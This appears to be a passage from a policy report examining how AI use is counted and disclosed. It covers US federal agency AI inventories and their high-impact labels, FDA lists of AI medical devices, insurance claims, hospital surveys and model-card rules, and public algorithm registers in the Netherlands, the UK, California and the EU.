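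| Later count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |
| Later count, without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 39.8% |

The lower starting figure comes from an early version of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, dated 17 December 2024, one day after the deadline for submissions. It covered 37 agencies, and by 23 January 2025 OMB had lists from 41. The four added were the Justice Department with 240 uses, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. Their total of 376 equals the difference between the two counts.

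The 105% figure compares a 2025 list that includes the Justice Department with a 2024 list that does not. The error is worse for risky uses. The early count had 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses and the later one had 351, and Justice accounts for all 124 added uses. The 445 high-impact uses in 2025 are 96% more than the early count but 27% more than the later one.

NASA accounts for much of the remaining growth, with 18 uses listed in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Jennifer Dooren, a NASA spokeswoman, told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development uses it had not reported before, partly because the reporting requirements had changed. She said there had been no major change in NASA's strategy or actual use.

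The two sets of rules support this explanation. Under the 2024 rules, according to OMB's summary, agencies had to list research only if it influenced decisions about individuals or was approved to move into operations. The 2025 instructions added research meant to develop particular AI applications for the agency's own use, which probably covers much of what NASA's engineers do.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that NASA and Commerce had reported the most AI uses of any agencies in fiscal year 2022. NASA's total later dropped to 18. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that officials at NASA and the Department of Energy said a clarified definition of research had reduced their 2024 totals. NASA's drop and its later return to second place were therefore largely due to changes in what it had to count.

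Without NASA, growth is about 51%, but that may still overstate new AI use. Energy's count rose from 79 uses to 340 after the clarification had cut its 2024 total, and without Energy as well, growth is 40%. Some of Energy's increase may be real, but other agencies may also have reported more thoroughly. Asked whether better reporting or new uses explained the government-wide rise, Wirtschafter told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA."

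### The high-impact label

AI Analytics' figures show how unevenly agencies applied the label.

| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All others | 1,480 | 29 | 2% |

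The figures vary partly because the agencies do different work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research. The last row is hard to interpret because some agencies, including Commerce, did not use the category in their lists.

The figure for Health and Human Services (HHS) is the most surprising, since the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact include diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care in public insurance. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* compared the department's 2024 and 2025 lists and found that none of the four uses given the older risk labels in 2024 was labeled high-impact in 2025.

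One of the four, a system built with the company Palantir, takes free text sent by border officials and extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families. HHS presumed the system to be high-impact but decided that it wasn't, reasoning that it only extracts data points and is not a principal basis for any decision covered by the rules.

Another tool processed reports about the safety of children released from government care. According to the 2024 entry, it would also recommend which reports staff should deal with first. A very similar 2025 entry, with a new title, describes extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but doesn't mention priorities. The register does not show whether HHS dropped the ranking or changed only the description. A lower rating is reasonable if HHS dropped the ranking, but if the tool still ranks reports, a child whose report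 it ranks last faces the same danger as before.

Agencies across the government presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not. Counting them would raise the high-impact share from 12.3% to 15.4%. Many of the explanations relied on the "principal basis" test, which agencies interpreted differently. The wording in M-25-21 is "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) withheld the high-impact label whenever an output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, applied the label even while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". Two Justice Department offices disagreed about whether what appears to be the same tool was high-impact. The tool, PATTERN, predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been linked to decisions on early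 release.

The presumption is weak because OMB's list of 15 categories covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. An agency rebuts the presumption by denying this same condition, so an agency that doubts the condition can argue that the presumption never applied. According to Brookings, the Biden-era requirement covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which is harder to deny for a tool that sorts cases before a person sees them.

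Wirtschafter called the current test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because people usually combine its output with their own judgement. Friedler suggested that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover a search engine that finds an applicant's file, and the agency would then have to provide testing, independent review and an appeals process for it.

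The critics have a stronger case when they object to the explanations. Under M-25-21, agencies must publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allow. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that HHS's justifications were only two sentences long. An outsider judging the Palantir system would need to know how often staff return to the original text and what happens when the system misses a parent's name. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and FedScoop acknowledged that it could not tell whether the department had misclassified anything.

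The high-impact label also affects whether the public has a say. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe AI that Veterans Affairs is developing to listen to calls to its crisis line and assess callers' suicide risk. They report that neither this nor most of their other examples had the label, so agencies did not have to consult anyone about them. They contrast this with Canada, where a directive requires a published risk score and impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens.

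### What auditors and researchers found

The early inventories were poor. FedScoop described the reporting as inconsistent and in some cases incorrect, citing work by Stanford researchers, its own journalists and a government audit. GAO's 2023 report examined 20 agencies' lists and found that five had given complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing life-cycle stage, and two had listed things they later decided were not AI. Agencies had listed roughly 1,200 uses, of which about 200 were in operation.

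GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. Homeland Security responded with its 2023 list, but GAO found that gaps remained. Checks like these can find errors in an agency's list, but an auditor would have to search the agency's software, contracts and offices to find AI uses it left off.

In 2025 GAO looked at generative AI in the inventories of 11 agencies. The number of AI uses listed rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative uses rose from 32 to 282, or from 6% of the total to 25%. GAO considered the data reliable enough for a general overview, but it had to confirm with the agencies which uses were generative. Of the 282, agencies had only proposed 84 and were still buying or developing another 75. More than half were therefore at an early stage, so the ninefold growth overstates how fast federal staff took up the technology.

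Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required risk information. Wirtschafter counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as in process, which is fair for a tool that already affects people. But many agencies had posted their lists before the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards, so some of the gaps were in work that OMB had given them until then to finish.

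AI Analytics reports that agencies were "silent" on each safeguard for about 71% of high-impact uses. This similar-looking figure needs more care because it is a share of all 445 high-impact uses, and agencies did not have to answer for pilots or uses still in development. The answers agencies did give are more informative. They reported that 16 high-impact uses had an established appeals process, 78 had one in progress, and 34 did not need one.

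### Why researchers cannot follow a use from year to year

OMB requires an identifier for each AI use and forbids agencies to reuse it, which should make it easy to follow a use over time. But its instructions let agencies delete the identifiers from their public lists. Brookings found none in the 2025 lists from Education, HHS, State and the General Services Administration, among others. OMB also left them out of its own combined files for 2023 and 2024.

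Wirtschafter therefore had to match uses by agency and name, and found just over 1,000 that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. Of the matched uses that had carried a risk label in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that triages threats at FBI field offices. Another eight uses gained the label for the first time.

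Together, those 175 and 32 uses make up 207 of the 351 labelled in 2024. The other 144, or 41%, had no match. Agencies may have ended them, renamed them or removed them from the public list. The HHS tool for child safety reports has a different title in each year, so matching by name would miss that it lost its label. The true number of downgrades is therefore probably higher than 32. Agencies already have to create identifiers, so publishing them would settle most of these cases with almost no extra work.

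### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies to find out what they had done.

Veterans Affairs made the most visible changes. It filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standards, but did not say how many, so there may have been none. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot.

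The Environmental Protection Agency removed the label from a records management system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Energy's change looks reasonable, since a general office assistant is not normally the basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the change came around the deadline and removed the duty to comply, so an outsider would want to see the reasoning. Energy did not respond to FedScoop.

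Some agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration, had identified no high-impact uses, so they had nothing to fix. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its updated inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and that nobody had completed an independent review. Five departments, including Justice, HHS and Homeland Security, neither posted an update nor replied.

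An agency that cannot meet a requirement can also waive it. Its chief AI officer must find that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had not undergone independent review. The Department of Energy had labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would have made a waiver unnecessary. Waivers may be rare because an agency can more easily avoid the same requirement by deciding that a tool is not a principal basis for decisions, or by returning it to a pilot.

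Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing risk information for its high-impact uses. But ICE had moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards.

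The update also corrected the entry for a high-impact translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews. The January list had placed the tool in pre-deployment, but according to the July list, ICE had deployed it in June 2025. Anyone who relied on the inventory would have believed for months that officers were not yet using it.

ICE retired two other high-impact tools. One, Hurricane Score, had since 2019 rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. The other screened job applicants' résumés and had been in use only since January 2026. It is unclear whether the inventory or the deadline influenced either decision. Homeland Security did not comment before publication. Wirtschafter guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended.

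## Health: lists of authorised devices and surveys of hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs lists its hospitals' AI uses in the federal inventory, but that inventory does not cover private or local hospitals. Outsiders learn about AI in those hospitals mainly from the Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised devices, the claims that hospitals and doctors send to insurers, and a voluntary survey.

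### How a device gets onto the FDA's list

A company that develops software to look for signs of bleeding in brain scans needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it, and there are three main routes. Most companies use the 510(k) route, showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category of device that competitors can later use for comparison. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

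Companies do not apply to join the FDA's AI list. According to the page that hosts it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summary of each decision or in the device's classification. Software whose summary mentions deep learning should therefore appear at the next update, but the FDA could miss the same software if the company calls it "advanced image processing". The agency encourages companies to put the relevant information in their summaries. It also warns that the list is "not a comprehensive resource", and gave much the same warning in the bulletin that launched it.

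Each entry has six fields: the date of the decision, the submission number, the device's name, the company, the medical specialty of the panel that led the review, and a product code. The entry also links to the FDA's record of the decision, but the summaries there leave out most of what a company may have submitted. No field records whether the company still sells the device.

### What the 1,614 entries count

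The FDA last updated its list of AI-enabled medical devices on 4 September 2026, when it had 1,614 entries. Alshahrani (2026) analysed all of them in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA authorised 18 of the devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of entries, and 96% of entries came through the 510(k) route.

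Each entry records one authorisation, so a company that gets three versions of one product authorised separately has three entries. Alshahrani merged entries that appeared to be for the same product and counted 1,195 devices, about a quarter fewer than the headline total.

About a quarter of the entries (399) are for imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT and MRI scanners. The AI is one part of the machine, where it might sharpen an image or reduce noise. A hospital that replaces an old scanner may acquire AI without anyone deciding to, and the radiologist may not know which parts of the image depend on it.

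The FDA also adds devices that earlier versions of the list missed. According to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the list had 691 devices in October 2023, but the September 2026 version has 807 with decisions up to the same date. A count made in 2023 would therefore have missed about one device in seven. The FDA can also leave the list unchanged for long periods, as it did between September 2024 and July 2025, according to Lenz's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (2025).

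Growth in authorisations has probably slowed, at least for now, although Alshahrani concludes that they continue to accelerate. The first half of 2026 had 181, only 3% more than the 176 in the first half of 2025. Matching the previous year's 43% growth would have required about 251. Late additions could explain a gap of 70, since the October 2023 list lacked 62 of that year's decisions. But the list seems to have become more complete, as a copy that IntuitionLabs examined in spring 2026 was only one entry short of the September version for the same period.

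Authorisation also does not prove that a device improves patients' health, although the FDA reviews safety and effectiveness first. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of every AI device authorised up to early December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Three is very few for a list that includes software for detecting disease, although the search could have missed trials that did not name the product. Few people would expect a mortality trial for some of the other devices, such as software that removes noise from a scan.

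### Language models on the list

The FDA does not yet mark devices that use large language models. On its page, the agency says only that it "will explore methods" to tag devices that contain foundation models, a group that includes language models. When Alshahrani copied the list in October 2026, none of its six fields was for such a tag.

If the tag covered only language models, it would not yet apply to any authorised device. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told the trade news site MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) also found none on the September list.

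A device can use generative AI without using a language model. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, a 2025 review of 1,016 authorisations, found over 100 devices that use AI to generate data but none that use language models. According to IntuitionLabs, a scan-prioritising product from Aidoc that the FDA authorised in 2026 is based on a foundation model. A tag for foundation models would therefore already apply to at least one device.

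In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that use generative AI. Under one proposal, according to MedTech Dive, developers of foundation models could voluntarily file information about them with the agency, which would keep it confidential. The FDA could then look up the model inside a device when reviewing it, even if the device's maker knew little about how the model worked. Hospitals would still need a public tag to learn which of their devices depended on the same model.

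### What insurance claims show about use

The FDA's list does not show how many hospitals, if any, use a device. Insurance claims are one way to find out, because US hospitals and doctors put a standard code on each procedure they bill for, and some of these codes apply only to procedures that use AI.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found 32 billing codes for medical AI, covering 16 procedures, and searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. One procedure, which builds a model of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, had 67,306 claims. Another, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, had 15,097. Together they made up 90% of all AI claims. Twelve of the 16 procedures had fewer than 1,000 claims each, and two had none.

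The claims can't show whether hospitals were using most of the more than 500 AI devices the FDA had authorised by then, because most AI has no billing code of its own. A hospital doesn't send a separate bill for the AI inside an X-ray machine. The code for computer-aided reading of mammograms covers both current systems and those from the 1990s, so Wu and colleagues had to leave it out. Radiology, the specialty with most of the authorised devices, is therefore underrepresented. The database also consisted largely of commercial insurance for people under 65, although heart disease is more common in older people. The codes had a median age of about a year, so many were too new to have been used much.

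The claims are better evidence about where AI is used. Wu and colleagues found at least one AI claim in 71% of postal areas with an academic hospital and in 9% of those without one. They cite a survey by researchers in the Netherlands that found a similar pattern, with 57% of academic hospitals using AI clinically, compared with 14% of general hospitals.

*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to the end of 2023, using a different database. Among 16 million insured adults, it found 14,133 uses of AI software on 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900. Annual uses rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. The same heart procedure accounted for 75% of all uses, compared with 74% in the earlier study.

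New codes could explain part of the twentyfold rise, since most of them did not exist in 2018, but they can't explain all of it. The other procedures had 3,558 uses over the six years. Even if all of those fell in 2023, the heart procedure would have had at least 3,381 uses that year, ten times the 2018 total for all procedures.

There are more codes now, and by March 2026 Serif Health, a healthcare data company, was tracking 48 of them for 21 groups of procedures. It acknowledges that much clinical use of AI is still part of a broader workflow or not billed separately. Claims can therefore show the minimum use of a few products, but not the total use of AI in medicine.

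### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body, surveys hospitals about their information technology, and the federal office for health IT analyses the answers. The office is known both as the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP) and as the Office of the National Coordinator (ONC).

ASTP (2025) reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI here means machine learning or other models that estimate something about the future, such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month. The AI counted only if it was part of the hospital's electronic record system or staff opened it from there. The figures exclude federal hospitals, including those of Veterans Affairs.

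| Hospitals | Using predictive AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| All that gave a usable answer | 71% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Urban | 81% |
| Rural | 56% |
| Customers of the leading record-software vendor | 90% |
| Customers of other vendors | 50% |

AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports the differences between urban and rural hospitals and between hospitals in health systems and independent ones. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, gives the figures by vendor.

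In 2024, 2,080 hospitals gave usable answers, down from 2,425 the year before. The United States has a little over 4,000 non-federal acute care hospitals, so the survey covered about half of them. ASTP found the five-point rise statistically significant, but it could still come from a change in which hospitals replied, as in the UK surveys of financial firms. The figures in the table imply that about 69% of respondents belonged to a hospital system. If that share had been ten points lower in 2023, the change in respondents alone would have produced a rise of about five points, unless the analysts adjusted for it.

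ASTP also excluded hospitals that answered "do not know", which is normal practice. In an inventory of AI, however, that answer is informative because it means the person answering for the hospital's technology couldn't tell whether the hospital was using a model to help make decisions about patients.

A regulator might learn more by asking the largest vendors which models each customer has switched on than by sending out thousands of questionnaires. Judging by the vendor figures, the leading vendor supplied about half of the hospitals that answered, and 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got models from their record vendor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Asking vendors would still miss the models that hospitals developed themselves, which about half reported using.

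The survey's data on generative AI are already dated. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* summarises an analysis of answers from 2,174 hospitals, collected between April and September 2024. Of those hospitals, 31.5% used generative AI within their record systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The headline counts both groups, which assumes that every hospital would carry out its plans on time.

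These are percentages of hospitals, not of models, and some of the growth was in administrative work. The share of hospitals using predictive AI for billing rose by 25 percentage points in a year, and the share using it for scheduling rose by 16. According to MedTech Dive, the survey also found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models in 2023 had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. The others may have had no way of knowing whether a model that worked on the vendor's test patients also worked on theirs.

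### The "model card" rule

A hospital that wants to judge a vendor's model needs to know what the model is for and how the vendor developed it. Since the end of 2024, a federal rule, HTI-1, has required vendors of certified health record software to provide this information about the predictive tools they supply. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

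The rule applies to technology that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. Vendors don't have to include any such tool, Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, but if they do, they must disclose its "source attributes". For a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, these would include:

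- who developed and funded it, and when they released or revised it;
- what it produces, what it is for and what it should not be used for;
- what data the developer trained and tested it on;
- whether it uses particular demographic data, social circumstances or measures of health.

Clinicians must be able to reach a plain-language version of each AI tool's description from within the software, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule requires this information to be given to users, so it doesn't by itself produce a national list. But a hospital compiling its own inventory could copy much of each entry from these descriptions.

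The government now wants to drop the requirement. ONC's proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the source attributes, which ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls AI "model cards". According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a February letter to ONC about the proposal.

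The committee that decides whether to switch a model on is more likely to read its model card than a doctor is during a shift, and the office may be right that few doctors do. If the committee rejected a model because of its card, that would not be counted as use by clinicians. Without the rule, a hospital could still ask for the same information in its contract, but a large hospital system can insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital, which is also less likely to have staff who can test the model themselves.

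The change would take effect when the final rule does, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has finalised it since.

### AI that falls between the sources

The table gives the most likely treatment of six kinds of AI that a hospital might have.

| AI in the hospital | FDA list | Insurance claims | AHA survey | Model card |
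|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction in an MRI scanner | Yes, if the summary mentions AI | No | No | No |
| Heart-scan analysis with its own billing code | Yes | Yes | Only if linked to the record system | No |
| Sepsis warning from the record vendor | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes, under HTI-1 |
| Risk model the hospital developed | Usually not | No | Yes, if linked to the record system | No |
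| Tool that drafts notes from a consultation | No | No | Yes, if linked to the record system | Probably not |
| Public chatbot on a doctor's phone | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means something different in each column. The FDA list identifies products but not the hospitals that have them. The survey's published results give only the share of hospitals with some AI of that kind, and a claim records that a doctor used the AI on a particular patient. Nobody could therefore combine the columns into a list of the AI at one hospital.

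Models that hospitals develop themselves are probably the most serious gap. They can influence treatment as much as a vendor's product, but no vendor has to describe them. The AHA survey shows that they are common, but not what they do. Hospitals also use laboratory tests that rely on machine learning, which Wu and colleagues excluded partly because they were outside the FDA's remit.

Some companies design their products to stay outside device regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. An inventory built from authorisations will miss more of the field if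 companies keep doing this.

The FDA has also created its own exception, a pilot called TEMPO that lets companies collect data from real patients without the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Patients can therefore receive treatment from a generative system even though the FDA's list of authorised devices correctly includes no generative systems.

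Use of general chatbots is the hardest to count. A doctor who describes a difficult case to one leaves no device record, insurance code or entry in the hospital's software. Surveys of doctors can help, but their questions need to be precise. IntuitionLabs reports that in American Medical Association surveys, the share of physicians with "any awareness or use" of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% by early 2026. The 81% could include both doctors who have only heard of a chatbot and doctors who consult one about every patient.

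## Public registers in the Netherlands, the UK, California and the EU

The Dutch and British governments also publish entries for individual public-sector algorithms, but neither created its register by statute. In both countries, people outside the register teams later asked how much was missing. They got a usable figure only in the Netherlands, where auditors asked organisations for their own lists of algorithms.

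### The Dutch Algorithm Register

The Netherlands launched its Algorithm Register in early 2022, partly in response to a motion in parliament. Public bodies, from ministries to small municipalities, use it to describe their algorithms. "Algorithm" is a broader term than AI and includes software that applies fixed legal rules without using machine learning.

By 5 June 2026, 513 organisations had joined the Algorithm Register and it held 1,450 descriptions, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). Of the descriptions, 41 were for high-risk AI systems, which face strict rules under the EU's AI Act, and 653 were for "impactful" algorithms. Just over half were in neither group. The number of descriptions had grown by 40% since July 2025 and the number of organisations by 9%, so most of the new descriptions probably came from organisations that had already joined.

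Roughly 150 of the 342 municipalities had no entries. Amsterdam had 69 and Utrecht 45, but Zwolle and Maastricht, each with more than 100,000 residents, had none. Schiermonnikoog, an island with about 1,000 residents, had one. A municipality with no entries may have no algorithms, or may not have listed them. The government could ask each of these municipalities to confirm that it has no algorithms, although one that had never searched its software might still confirm this.

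### How the auditors arrived at 433 systems

In 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit, surveyed AI use in central government. It picked 70 organisations for their effect on citizens and businesses, including ministries, benefits agencies and the police. It asked each to list the AI systems it was using and any it had experimented with in the past five years. All 70 replied, but the results count them as 69 organisations because three ministries sent a joint answer. The court's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) reported 433 systems, of which 22, or 5%, were in the public register.

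The organisations reported the 433 systems themselves. The auditors followed up on blank fields and interviewed 11 organisations, but did not check whether the lists were correct or complete. They also left out military and national security systems, and chatbots that civil servants used on personal accounts. The true total was therefore probably higher. Even so, the organisations reported about 20 times as many systems to the auditors as they had put in the register.

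The 5% figure makes the register look worse than it was, because many of the 433 systems were not in use.

| Status in 2024 | Systems |
|---|---|
| Experiment under way | 167 |
| Ended | 141 |
| In use | 120 |
| Unknown | 5 |

Nobody had to register every system, and an entry about an abandoned experiment is of little use to a citizen. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered 18% of the systems in use and omitted 98. In a letter reproduced in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), some Dutch senators later wrote that only 5% of high-risk systems were registered. The auditors had given that share for all systems, and did not report how many high-risk systems were registered.

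In the audit, organisations reported having weighed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems that were in use or under trial (46%). They had not done so for 81 systems (28%) and did not know for 74 (26%). *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, describes more than half of the systems as having no such assessment, which combines "no" with "don't know". Some of those 74 systems may have had an assessment, though it is concerning that the organisations didn't know. The auditors did not examine the quality of the assessments, many of which were privacy checks and some of which were quick scans.

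Organisations also rated their own systems, putting 155 of the 287 in the AI Act's minimal-risk category, 60 in limited risk and 30 in high risk. They did not know where the other 42 belonged. The auditors noted an incentive to choose a low category, because high-risk systems must eventually meet much stricter requirements. The ratings were inconsistent. Three organisations that compared fingerprints with AI put their systems in three different categories. All three ratings could be correct if the organisations used the systems for different purposes, since the Act classifies uses rather than software, but several organisations told the auditors that their ratings were provisional.

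### Registration without a legal duty

The Dutch parliament asked the government whether registration should be legally compulsory. In September 2025 the interior ministry replied that it did not consider this appropriate for the time being, pointing to the register's growth from 675 entries in January to 1,000 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The ministry also described plans for standards that independent auditors could use to check how public bodies manage algorithms.

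The Dutch register is backed by political promises rather than a law. All ministries promised that by the end of 2025 they would register the high-risk AI systems they use, and national policy set the same deadline for impactful systems. The interior ministry checks each entry before publication, which can catch a poor description but not a system that nobody submitted.

The tax authority is an example of how much work one organisation might have. In 2025 it had no high-risk systems and 84 impactful algorithms, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. It had dealt with 39 of the algorithms, grouping some together, and had published 35 entries. Because of this grouping, a complete register could have fewer than 84 entries for the authority. The separate benefits agency, whose officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, did not expect to finish until 2026,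 after the national deadline.

The register's 41 high-risk entries in 2026 can't be compared directly with the 30 high-risk systems in the 2024 audit, because the register also covers municipalities and other local bodies, which the audit left out. All 30 could still be missing from the register if the 41 entries are for other systems. A repeat of the audit that matched each listed system to its register entry would show which systems are missing.

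### The UK's transparency records

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. The standard is a template in which a public body explains how an algorithmic tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions. The completed record goes into a public repository.

The records cover very different tools. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the UK government's Data in government blog, gives examples including the supercomputer behind the Met Office's weather forecasts, a system that issues energy rebates without an application, and a tool that helps Camden Council in London find tenants who are falling behind on rent. Of these, only the Camden tool singles out people who may be in trouble, and councils don't have to publish records.

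Government sources give different dates for when the standard became mandatory. The official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* says the government announced in February 2024 that the standard "will become a requirement" for central departments. The blog post describes a phased rollout from March 2024. A 2026 article on the OECD's website, *Designing transparency for government AI*, says reporting became mandatory in 2025 for departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that work at some distance from ministers. These dates can all be right if each describes a different stage, but the choice of date affects whether a department with no records at the end of 2024 was months late or not yet required to report.

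There were few records in 2024. *How is AI being used in UK government?*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, counts two new ones that year before The Guardian asked about the lack of transparency in November. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough" the need to be open about its algorithms.

In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, noted in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the repository had only 33 records that January. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the standard, agreed that there should be more and told the committee that publication had already sped up. The committee asked DSIT to report within six months on whether departments were complying, and was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the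 public sector.

The committee also cited a National Audit Office survey in which 37% of 87 government bodies, or about 32, had deployed AI. This figure isn't comparable with the 33 records, because the survey counted bodies, one body can have many tools, and councils had published some of the records. The register also doesn't track AI use exactly. AI that only helps civil servants search their own files may not need a record, while a rule-based system that affects the public may need one.

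In written answers to Parliament, ministers later gave inconsistent totals of over 70 in July 2025 (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*) and "over 36" that November (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*). The lower figure was probably out of date, since the OECD article counted 125 records in April 2026.

The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March of that year, and the OECD article reports that it did. But a department could meet this target without publishing anything about a tool it had overlooked. The promise also left out the public bodies attached to departments, even though the standard is mandatory for those that serve or deal with the public. Some of these bodies inspect businesses, and their tools can influence which ones they visit. The Dutch auditors at least had a list to compare with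 the register, but no one can calculate a rate of coverage from these 125 records without knowing how many tools should have one.

### Inventories required by law in California and the EU

A California law passed in 2023, Assembly Bill 302, requires the state's Department of Technology to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to. A system qualifies if it assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about housing, jobs, credit, health care or criminal justice. This is broader than the US federal test, under which AI must be "a principal basis" for a decision. In California, a score that an official merely takes into account could qualify. But an agency could still report that it had no such systems if it didn't think of its fraud score as assisting a decision.

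Article 71 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets up a database that the European Commission runs, and Article 49 determines who must register. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, must register itself and the product before putting it on the market. A city government that wants to use the software must also register its use, because it is a public authority, but a supermarket chain that buys the same software doesn't have to. The database would therefore show which public bodies use the product but not which private companies do, just as the FDA's list of medical devices doesn't show which hospitals use them.

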